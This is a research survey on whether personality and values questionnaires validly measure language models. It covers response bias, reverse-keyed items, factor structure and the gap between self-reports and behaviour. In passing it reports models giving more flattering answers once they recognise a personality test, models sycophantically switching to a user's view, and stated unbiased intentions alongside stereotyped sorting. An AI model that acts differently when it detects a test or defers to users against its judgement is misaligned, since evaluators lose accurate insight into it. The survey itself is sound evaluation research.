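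A model's judgements can flip between languages even if the order of its priorities doesn't change. For example, when reasoning in English, a model might condemn narrators whose conduct scores above 5 for harm, but when reasoning in Chinese, only those who score above 6, so it would reverse its verdict on every case between 5 and 6. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated how strongly considerations such as care and loyalty influenced each model's verdicts. The order of these influences had an average rank correlation of 0.88 across language conditions, yet the models' highest flip rates ranged from 16 to 37 percent.

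### Differences that remain after the controls

Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the same 224 scenarios in English and Russian, with two acceptable options in each. They scored how often a model chose the secular option over the religious one, and how often it chose autonomy over obedience. Switching to Russian changed the secular score by an average of 0.036 and the autonomy score by 0.029, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' rank order correlated between languages at 0.79 for the secular score and 0.90 for the autonomy score. By comparison, average scores differed by as much as 0.22 depending on whether the model was advising someone, acting for them or judging their behaviour.

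The shifts were larger than the noise between repeated runs, which was almost zero. But when Didenko and colleagues treated each scenario as one observation and corrected for the number of tests, no single model's shift was statistically significant. Ten of the eleven models still moved towards autonomy in Russian, possibly because the translation made that option slightly more attractive. An earlier study by the same group, which used different questions and models, often found larger differences between languages than between models, so the small effect of Russian may not carry over to other questionnaires.

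Of all the differences, translation explains the leniency of Chinese reasoning least well, although the assigned persona and the shorter reasoning may account for part of it. The gap between English and languages such as Hindi also remains when the text and labels are native, but lower skill explains it better than different values do. There is little evidence that a language by itself gives a model its speakers' values, though it may do so when the prompt asks the model to play a person, as in the questionnaires on self-worth and perfectionism. Li and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, so the leniency could be specific to Chinese or appear in any language other than English.

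## Whether the questionnaires measure a trait at all

A model could get the same scores under every wording and in every language without having a trait that corresponds to them. The scores may instead reflect a response bias, such as a tendency to choose high numbers. To check for this in people, psychologists use *reverse-keyed items*, which describe the opposite end of a trait. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a neuroticism score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it, so the two answers cancel for someone who agrees with everything.

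### Separating the trait from the bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this check to 56 post-trained models, treating each as a single respondent. Forty-six had public weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the other ten were proprietary, including Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models. All 56 models answered the same 300-item Big Five questionnaire as 20,993 people, and a set of questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk that 1,507 people had completed. Meyer and colleagues count each scale or task for a single trait as one instrument, for a total of 29. They presented each item in a fresh chat, with randomness turned off.

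They assume that each answer has the form

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the raw answer and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale). The keying, k, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The respondent's level of the trait is θ (theta), and b is their response bias, positive if they lean towards high numbers and negative if towards low ones. The last term, ε (epsilon), is noise that differs from item to item.

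Reversing an item flips the effect of the trait but not that of the bias. Over many items the noise averages out, so the average raw answer to forward items, F, is θ + b, and the average raw answer to reversed items, R, is 2m − θ + b. Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items of an extraversion scale and 3.8 on the reversed ones. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = +1.0. A researcher who used only the forward items would score the model at 4.2 and call it an extravert. One who used only the reversed items would subtract the answers from 6 and get 2.2, the score of an introvert. A researcher can therefore produce either profile from the same model by choosing the items.

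### What the models differ in

The same logic shows whether trait or bias accounts for the differences between respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reversed averages, and the correlation between F and R will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will rise and fall together and the correlation will be positive. Meyer and colleagues found opposite signs in models and people on all five traits:

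| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

If trait and bias are independent and there is little noise, this correlation, ρ (rho), equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, divided by their sum. The share of the differences that comes from bias is therefore

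π = (1 + ρ) / 2

By this formula, bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people.

The result does not depend on the five of the 56 models that gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations stayed between +0.55 and +0.74. Language models often misread negation, which is common in reversed items, but using only reversed items without negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

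The proprietary models did better. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly double it on openness and extraversion. The correlation between F and R was still positive, though very uncertain because there were only ten such models.

Older models said yes too often, as we might expect given that post-training rewards agreeable answers. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) subtracted each model's score on reversed items from its score on forward items, which gives 2b in the notation above. The difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the average over a million people was close to zero. But in the newer panel, some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

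*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that five models leaned away from agreement when they answered questions about legal texts. In English, GPT-4o rejected the statement in 1,265 of 3,394 cases when it chose between two labelled options, and in 2,145 when it answered yes or no. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts better fit a tendency to reject the statement. When the question was "Do you disagree?", GPT-4o had to answer "yes" to reject the statement, and it still did so in 1,918 cases. The other four models also rejected statements more often in every yes-or-no version than with the labelled options. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish, so even the direction of a model's bias may not carry over from one task to another.

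### Why reliability falls when items are balanced

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, using either the average correlation between its items or *Cronbach's alpha*, which uses that average to estimate the reliability of the whole scale. An alpha above 0.7 is usually considered acceptable. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers gave alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good evidence of a single underlying trait. On instruments where about half the items are reversed, the average correlation was close to zero, and on one gambling task alpha was −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, items tended to correlate less with each other as the share of reversed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

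The response model explains the pattern. Once scoring flips the reversed items, a bias towards high numbers raises scores on forward items and lowers them on reversed ones. Items with the same keying then correlate positively, and items with opposite keying correlate negatively. A ten-item scale with five reversed items has 20 same-keyed pairs and 25 opposite-keyed pairs, so if models differ only in bias, the average correlation is slightly below zero. If all ten items are forward, every pair correlates positively, and the bias is indistinguishable from a trait.

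Gambling tasks have the same weakness. If the riskier option is always B, a model that tends to pick B will look like a risk-taker. The equivalent of a reversed item is a problem in which A is riskier. Meyer and colleagues found more bias on the risk instruments than on the personality ones, so swapping a questionnaire for a task does not remove the problem. The pattern also held in all ten prompting conditions they tried, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The conditions varied whether earlier items stayed visible, how the researchers read off the answers, and whether the options ran in the usual order.

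Reversing the answer scale for half of the items might separate trait from bias without adding new items, but nobody has tested this. Reversing it for every item doesn't help.

### Whether the models share a disposition

The shares of 81 to 90 percent, like the ICC, depend on how much the models differ, so they don't show whether the models have traits in common. If every model had an agreeableness of exactly 4.5 and they differed only in bias, F and R would correlate at +1 and bias would account for 100 percent of the differences, even though every model was very agreeable. The low internal consistency on balanced scales has the same limitation, because it also depends on models differing in the trait.

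Even a small bias can account for much of the variation in scores if the traits barely vary. Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 among both models and people, but the standard deviation of trait levels is 0.6 among people and 0.1 among models. Bias then accounts for 10 percent of the differences between people and 80 percent of those between models. In the real data, the models also had larger biases. On average across the instruments with reversed items, the size of the bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. That last figure somewhat understates the bias of individual people, because it comes from averaging the answers of thousands of people whose biases partly cancel.

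The stronger evidence against a shared disposition is that Meyer and colleagues found the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on every trait, whereas 56 agreeable models would cluster well above it. But a midpoint score need not mean a moderate trait. A model that answers 4 to everything has F = R = 4, so its estimated trait is exactly 3. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Position* about claims that a model's personality is human-like. People's Big Five averages also lie fairly near the middle, from 2.89 to 3.66 in one large sample, so a model that ignores the content of mixed items can get human-like scores by accident.

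Some leading models score far from the midpoint in other studies. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 2.11 on neuroticism and 4.69 on conscientiousness, compared with a conscientiousness average of 3.55 for people. The questionnaire was the Big Five Inventory, and four of the nine conscientiousness items on its standard 44-item form are reverse-scored. A model that answered 5 to all nine would score only 3.2, so a habit of choosing high numbers can't explain 4.69, and GPT-5 must have responded to what the items meant.

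*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found a common profile in nine models from six companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most described themselves as open, emotionally stable, conscientious and agreeable, and they scored low on social dominance, the wish for some groups to rank above others. The dominance scale has equal numbers of forward and reversed items, so a bias toward agreeing with every item would, on its own, have produced a score at the midpoint.

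The evidence is weaker for traits that concern feelings. Even after five attempts, 27 percent of the emotional stability items got no valid answer, compared with fewer than 4 percent of the dominance items. The high scores on emotional stability therefore come only from the items that got valid answers. Some models may treat a question about moods as not applicable to an AI, but the count of missing answers also includes refusals and replies in the wrong format.

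The models with these profiles are mostly newer and more capable than the open ones in the 56-model panel. A shared, favourable self-description is therefore compatible with the finding that bias dominates the differences between models. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that language models have no dispositions. Their title claims more than their variance shares can support, because those shares measure how models differ, not what they have in common.

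### Answers that sound good

Part of the contrast between the midpoint result and the favourable profiles may come from how many questions the models saw at once. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes and started a new session for each batch. GPT-4's scores moved towards the ends of the scales that people generally admire:

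| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average shift was very large, at 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Going from one question to ten shifted Llama 3's answers by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62, and Llama 2's by only 0.18.

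Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. They propose that models recognise the questions as a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the test from five random items more than 90 percent of the time. When the prompt announced a Big Five survey, GPT-4's answers to a single question shifted about as much as they did with five questions and no announcement. This second result is stronger evidence for their explanation, because asking several questions together also changes other things, such as letting the model match its answers to each other.

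A growing habit of agreeing can't account for the shift. With only reversed items, such a habit would have made GPT-4 look less conscientious as the batches grew, but its scores still moved in the desirable direction. Reversing every item was the only change that reduced the shift, from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54.

Reverse-keyed items do not catch social desirability bias. A model biased toward appearing calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. In the response model, this bias affects θ, not b. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and use it to argue that the bias they measured is not social desirability. A balanced questionnaire is therefore not enough to establish a trait, because a model could pass with a large, coherent θ that appears only when it recognises a test.

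Meyer and colleagues put each item in a fresh chat, the condition in which GPT-4's scores were closest to the midpoint. The trait estimates might have been further from the midpoint if they had given all the models twenty items at a time. They did rerun the questionnaires with earlier items visible, but from those runs they report only the link between reversed items and reliability, not how far the estimates were from the midpoint. Shao and colleagues also sent each item separately and still found favourable profiles, but their requests included details of the questionnaire and asked about stable tendencies, which may have had the same effect as telling the models they were being tested.

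Experimenters could settle this by giving the same models the same balanced items in both ways. If θ stays the same, the favourable profile is at least a stable self-description. If θ changes by a standard deviation, the score depends mainly on whether the prompt looks like a test.

### Whether the answers have the structure of personality

Researchers can also examine which answers vary together. When people take a Big Five questionnaire, the items fall into five groups, one for each trait, and answers within a group are correlated. Researchers use *factor analysis* to look for such groups in the data, and *confirmatory factor analysis* to test how well a grouping fixed in advance fits. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is at or near 1 for an excellent fit. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.

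A single model's answers vary too little for this analysis, so Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas, described in lines such as "I love to hike". No model's answers fell into the five groups. GPT-4 came closest, with a CFI of 0.53 or 0.58 depending on whether it could see its earlier answers. Its alpha was at least 0.90 in both cases. Alpha can be read as reliability only if the assumed grouping fits, so Sühr and colleagues argue that these high values mean little.

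The cut-off of 0.95 makes the models look worse than they are, because human answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short of it, with a CFI of 0.71. When Sühr and colleagues tested one trait at a time, the CFI averaged 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people. GPT-4 therefore came close to the human pattern within each trait but separated the five traits poorly.

Later results are mixed. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models' answers to a questionnaire about study habits had CFIs of 0.71 to 0.83 for the intended grouping of questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, reports that the groupings found in humans generally fit models' questionnaire answers poorly, but that a method that infers values from free text largely recovered Schwartz's circular arrangement of values.

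The clearest success comes from *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), in which newer models such as Qwen 3.5 Plus simulated individual people. In all four models' answers, "is reserved" fell in the same group as "is talkative", and "can be somewhat careless" in the same group as "does a thorough job". Resampling the data barely changed the groups. A general bias towards high numbers would have grouped all the items together instead of by trait.

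But this success was with simulated people. Like the circle of values that Rozen and colleagues recovered with their value anchors, it shows that a model has learned which characteristics go together, not that the model has any of them when it answers as itself.

### Earlier evidence of reliability

Several studies concluded that questionnaires work well on language models. Serapio-García and colleagues reported high reliability, but their prompts assigned different levels of each trait, which created real differences for the questionnaire to detect. The finding holds for personas but gives little evidence about the models' default characters.

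Other positive results are easier to explain by bias. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations and concluded that the answers generally met the standard criteria for validity. All 13 statements were favourable, so none was reversed. To vary the answers, the researchers gave a random answer to the first question and kept all the earlier answers in the context. A run that started with a 6 could therefore continue with high numbers, and the items would correlate whatever they measured. A uniform bias would not explain why the answers distinguished usefulness from ease of use. But all four items about ease began with "It is easy to", so the models may have answered them similarly because of the shared wording.

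*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a review, calls reproducible differences between models the most robust finding in the field. But these differences could come from biases rather than traits, because biases are reproducible too. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias kept its direction and approximate size within a questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires and tasks. In Shao and colleagues' study, a classifier identified which of the nine models had produced the answers 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. It was right 67 to 78 percent of the time using only the pattern of missing answers, which contains no trait scores.

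Agreement between two questionnaires is not much better evidence. Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) explain in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* that, in people, a response style shared across two rating-scale measures can inflate the correlation between them and weaken their correlation with anything measured another way.

**A test written for language models.** *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* seems at first to be a counterexample. Its items describe habits of chat assistants, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and about half of the original pool was reversed. It found five factors across the 25 models, with alphas of at least 0.93, even though balancing the items should have lowered reliability.

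The scoring may explain why they didn't. It reversed items that correlated negatively with the factor, regardless of their meaning. If models that agree with "I add disclaimers" also tend to agree with its opposite, the two items correlate positively, so neither is reversed and alpha stays high. Comparing the signs with the intended keying of the 100 items in the final version would show whether this happened. One warning sign is that the test also included short scenarios with four possible responses, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the rated statements about the same habits, with an average correlation of −0.07.

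### Differences that bias cannot explain

Models differ in ways that go beyond response bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or morally good each word is. They repeated this five times, collecting 74.9 million ratings, and split the variance as in generalisability theory, with words in place of contexts.

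The word part, which is what all the models agree on, accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance on average. The model part is response bias. The model-by-word part, which is how one model's view of a particular word departs from both, accounted for 16.9 percent, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for how masculine or feminine a word seems.

These departures were also related across scales. A model's departures on the other scales predicted its departures on a given scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' departures did. This is hard to explain if models differ only in bias and noise.

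The result doesn't show that the personality questionnaires measure traits, because having an unusual view of which words are feminine is different from having a level of extraversion. Some of the individuality might also disappear if the prompt were paraphrased, since repeating the same prompt doesn't test the effect of its wording. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the individuality would persist in a fuller context and whether it predicts a model's behavior.

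## Experiments that pair self-descriptions with behavioural tasks

A model that calls itself cautious may not act cautiously. Experimenters test this by giving it a questionnaire and a task in which caution makes a difference, then checking whether the results agree. They have mostly found weak links between the two, or none. The main exception is when a model answers questions about one particular behaviour and then performs it in the same conversation.

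### Broad traits and everyday behaviours

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They also completed four tasks adapted from research on people:

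- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Most cards earn points, but a few carry a large penalty.
- Implicit bias: the model assigns words to one of two social groups, and the score shows how strongly it associates one group with the good or stereotypical words.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. Its confidence should match its accuracy, and the two ratings should match each other.
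- Sycophancy: the model judges a moral dilemma, then judges it again after the user has stated the opposite view. The score is how often it switches.

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the relationship between most pairs of traits and tasks. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, people with strong self-regulation take fewer, and agreeable people are more likely to conform. The researchers ran each model 27 times per task, using three system prompts, three randomness settings and three repetitions. They then estimated how its trait scores related to its behaviour across the runs.

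About 24 percent of the links between self-descriptions and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent went in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Counting all links, whether or not they were significant, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43 to 50 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, GPT-4o 68 percent and Qwen3 235B 82 percent. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance, and with 12 models there is about a one in four chance that at least one would reach that threshold by luck.

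Han and colleagues also assigned personas to models and tested how well questionnaire and behavioural scores predicted whether a model had one. For an agreeable persona, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 36. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 0.95 to 1.38, depending on how the persona was worded. A persona with strong self-regulation also clearly affected questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking. The plain-language summary of *The Personality Illusion* describes the effect on behaviour as much weaker, which is more accurate than saying there was none, because the personas did affect sycophancy significantly under some wordings.

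### Asking about the behaviour itself

The Big Five may be the wrong measure to use, because psychologists can predict a specific behaviour better by asking about that behaviour than by measuring broad traits. According to Icek Ajzen's 1991 *theory of planned behaviour*, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on whether they think the action is a good idea (attitude), whether they feel that others expect it (subjective norm) and whether they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while the correlation for broad traits is rarely above about 0.20.

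Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, wrote questions of this kind for the same four tasks. Before the card task, for example, a model rated its agreement with "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" on a seven-point scale. Each task had two such strategies:

| Task | First strategy | Second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Avoid losses | Seek gains |
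| Sycophancy | Judge independently | Defer when uncertain |
| Honesty | Match confidence to accuracy | Keep confidence stable |
| Implicit bias | Sort without bias | Sort fast and intuitively |

The behaviour score measured how closely the model's choices matched the strategy in the questionnaire. The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and varied three parts of the design:

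1. The questionnaire asked either about the specific behaviour or about the Big Five.
2. The model did the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in separate ones.
3. Runs differed either in their settings (randomness, random seed and one of three very short system prompts) or in their persona. The 30 personas included a former Olympic discus thrower and a retired Saudi businessman.

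Neither the questionnaire nor the task told the model to act in line with its answers. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated the correlations within each model and then averaged them across models. When only the settings varied, the results for the specific questions were:

| Task | Self-report | One conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
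| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within a single conversation, the average correlation for the three tasks under deliberate control (all except implicit bias) was 0.40, close to the human figure. The choice of question mattered, since the correlation between subjective norm and sycophancy was only 0.19. The Big Five did not predict behaviour. Its strongest correlations with behaviour on the three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and only 3 of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance.

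The correlations varied widely between models. Within a single conversation, the correlation for honesty was 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In separate conversations, the average of 0.53 came mostly from Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, which had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 in a single conversation to −0.14 in separate ones.

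Personas made the self-reports more repeatable, raising the correlation between intentions stated in two conversations from 0.53 to 0.67. But they did not restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any of the other nine models. In separate conversations, the correlation between self-report and behaviour fell to 0.38 for honesty and reached only 0.09 for sycophancy.

### How a questionnaire primes the task

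Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the collapse for sycophancy to *priming*, in which earlier text influences what the model does next. Models never switched to the user's view after answering questions about judging independently. They switched 43 percent of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 55 percent of the time with no questionnaire in the context. The questions were only about the model's opinion of a strategy, but the model treated them much like an instruction to follow it.

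The card task shows the same effect. Models turned over about 8 cards after questions about avoiding losses, 19 after questions about seeking gains, and 9 with no questionnaire, so the questions about avoiding losses matched how the models already behaved.

The self-reports changed less than the behaviour between the two session types. Answers about sycophancy correlated at 0.59 across them, while behaviour scores correlated at −0.02. A high correlation between self-reports and behaviour within one conversation may therefore mean only that the questionnaire influenced how the model then behaved. It is weak evidence of how the model will treat a user who has never given it a questionnaire.

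Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither cards nor dilemmas, changed what the models did. After answering it, they turned over 13 cards instead of 9 and switched to the user's view in 17 percent of dilemmas instead of 55 percent. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that when a model describes itself, traits and values become more prominent in its context. But they did not test a neutral questionnaire of the same length for comparison, so any long series of questions might have had this effect. Either way, a safety tester who asks a model about its character and then tests it in the same conversation may get a misleadingly good result.

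### Why implicit bias ran the other way

The models' stated intentions to sort words without bias were linked to more biased sorting. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing it more. They suggest that safety training teaches models to state unbiased intentions but leaves their associations between words unchanged. This inverse relationship was strongest in the two Claude models, at −0.97 and −0.95, and close to zero in Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick.

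A simpler explanation is the way behaviour was scored. The models' sorting hardly changed between runs, but the score depends on which strategy the questionnaire described. Stereotypical sorting is a poor match for "sort without bias" and presumably a good match for "sort fast and intuitively". A model that always shows the same strong bias can therefore produce a strongly negative correlation between stated intention and behaviour score. For example, it might rate its intention to sort without bias at 7 and get a low behaviour score, then rate its intention to sort intuitively at 3 and get a high one.

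The data fit this explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the implicit bias results form two clusters, one for each strategy. When they compared matched pairs of runs using raw bias scores, the correlation was only 0.16. Models that say they will sort without bias still produce stereotypical pairings, so a questionnaire is a poor way to check for bias. But the negative correlation isn't good evidence that a stronger intention goes with more bias.

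The results for honesty and sycophancy also form two clusters. In separate conversations, the task did not mention either strategy, so the correlation mainly shows whether a model prefers the strategy it already follows. This provides roughly one comparison per model on each task, not the 54 observations in the analysis, so the averages are less certain than their confidence intervals imply. The two honesty strategies also aren't opposites, and a model could reasonably endorse both. Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty result provisional.

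### Variation within a model and differences between models

Both experiments mainly compared runs of the same model under slightly different settings. Suppose one model always describes itself as independent and rarely gives way to users, while another always describes itself as deferential and often gives way. A questionnaire would be an excellent way to choose between them, but the correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour within each model would be about zero, because only noise varies between its runs.

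Unreliable measurement may explain much of the Big Five's failure to predict behaviour. When only the settings varied, a model's Big Five scores in one conversation correlated at just 0.01 to 0.10 with its scores in another conversation under the same settings. Nearly all the variation was noise, which can't predict behaviour in a separate conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that unreliable measurement is not the cause, because answers to different items on the same trait agreed well when models had personas. But this internal consistency doesn't show that differences between runs would recur.

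The same experiment produced different results when it compared the 11 models with each other. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, as expected, and those that called themselves conscientious tended to be more honest, though this link was not statistically significant. Models that called themselves more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what research on people predicts. The specific questions, which worked much better within a model, only weakly separated the models from each other. Eleven models are too few to determine which questionnaire is better for choosing between models.

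### Tests across larger groups of models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared models by giving 17 of them established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and pairing each test with a request that a user might make. The models wrote reference letters for men and women (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to otherwise identical Black and white users (racism), and gave advice on everyday dilemmas (moral values). One model could not follow the task instructions, which left 16.

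The test scores correlated with each other as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with the corresponding behaviour, and the moral value scores correlated with behaviour only weakly or negatively. Larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism test but recommend neighbourhoods less equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

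The signs of the negative correlations are uncertain, because with 16 models a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.5 to be statistically significant. The study also used only one task per attitude. Counting gendered words in letters may measure a convention of the genre more than the hostile beliefs covered by the sexism test. Even so, the results give a company no reason to use these tests to pick the model least likely to discriminate.

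Human traits may also describe the differences between models poorly. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using the paper's own questionnaire about the habits of chat assistants. The 25 models each answered 20 ordinary requests five times, and 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged 0.09 across five habits, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

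Self-reported caution, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, correlated at −0.14 with human ratings. Noisy ratings can't easily explain this result, because the human ratings were most reliable for caution. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. Correcting for unreliable measurement left the correlations for the other four habits between −0.18 and 0.26.

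Three language models also rated the replies. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model engages with and adapts to the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who checks a questionnaire only against language-model ratings could therefore conclude that it works when human ratings would not support that. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

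### Questionnaires and replies to ordinary users

Some tasks from psychology are unlike what chat assistants normally do. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing benevolence, for example, if people who score high on benevolence tend to rate it as similar.

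The researchers calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply. They averaged the log probabilities to get a score for every Schwartz value and Big Five trait, then ranked the scores within each model. Rankings from two questionnaires on the same values correlated at 0.74, and rankings from two Big Five questionnaires correlated at 0.77. The questionnaire rankings correlated with the reply rankings at only about 0.3 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for traits.

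Song and colleagues tested the materials on people. Questionnaire scores predicted which replies participants identified with, even among those whose data the researchers had not used to label the replies. The weak link between scores and replies in models is therefore not simply due to the questions and replies being unrelated.

But the probability of a complete reply also depends on its length and phrasing, and these may mask the influence of values. Correcting for length did not remove the gap between the two methods. With only five traits, the ranking for a single model is also very imprecise. On the longer Big Five questionnaire, the correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3 235B and −0.50 for Gemma 3 27B.

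Models might give coherent questionnaire answers because they can tell what each item measures. When Song and colleagues asked them to identify the value or trait, they scored 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 on the replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. After the rewrite, the trait an item measured explained 24 percent of the variation in the models' Big Five answers, down from 49 percent. The effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain.

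The gap between questionnaire answers and replies widened when models were given personas. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an elderly or a left-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale where 1 means the same direction of change and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.60 for one questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. A model can therefore reflect how a group tends to fill in a questionnaire without giving the kind of advice that its members prefer.

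### Tasks chosen because they work on people

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes only tasks in which people's behaviour correlated with their self-reports. The researchers tested tasks on Chinese participants and revised or replaced those that failed. After three rounds, they had 11 tasks whose scores correlated with the relevant part of a Big Five questionnaire at 0.21 to 0.54. Selecting tasks this way probably inflates the correlations somewhat, and the researchers have not yet checked the correlations on a new group. In each task, a participant or model gives a number, such as how many points to share, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the number and the explanation together.

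The main measure is the average squared difference between self-reports and decisions across the five traits, with both scored on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.445 for people and higher for 11 of the 14 models, with a maximum of 2.17 for MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3 1.7B had the lowest difference, 0.19, but most of its scores were near the middle of the scale, so it showed little sign of any trait.

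Much of the gap between how the models describe themselves and how they decide comes from flattering self-reports. The models rated their own neuroticism from 1.08 to 3.00, but their decisions scored between 2.49 and 3.58. A model could therefore shrink its gap by describing itself as average, without changing its decisions.

For choosing a model, it matters more whether models that rate themselves higher on a trait also score higher on it in their decisions. In the average scores that Yang and colleagues publish for the 14 models, self-reports and decisions correlate at 0.45 for conscientiousness, −0.42 for neuroticism and between −0.17 and 0.07 for the other three traits. None of these correlations differs significantly from zero, and their mean is about zero.

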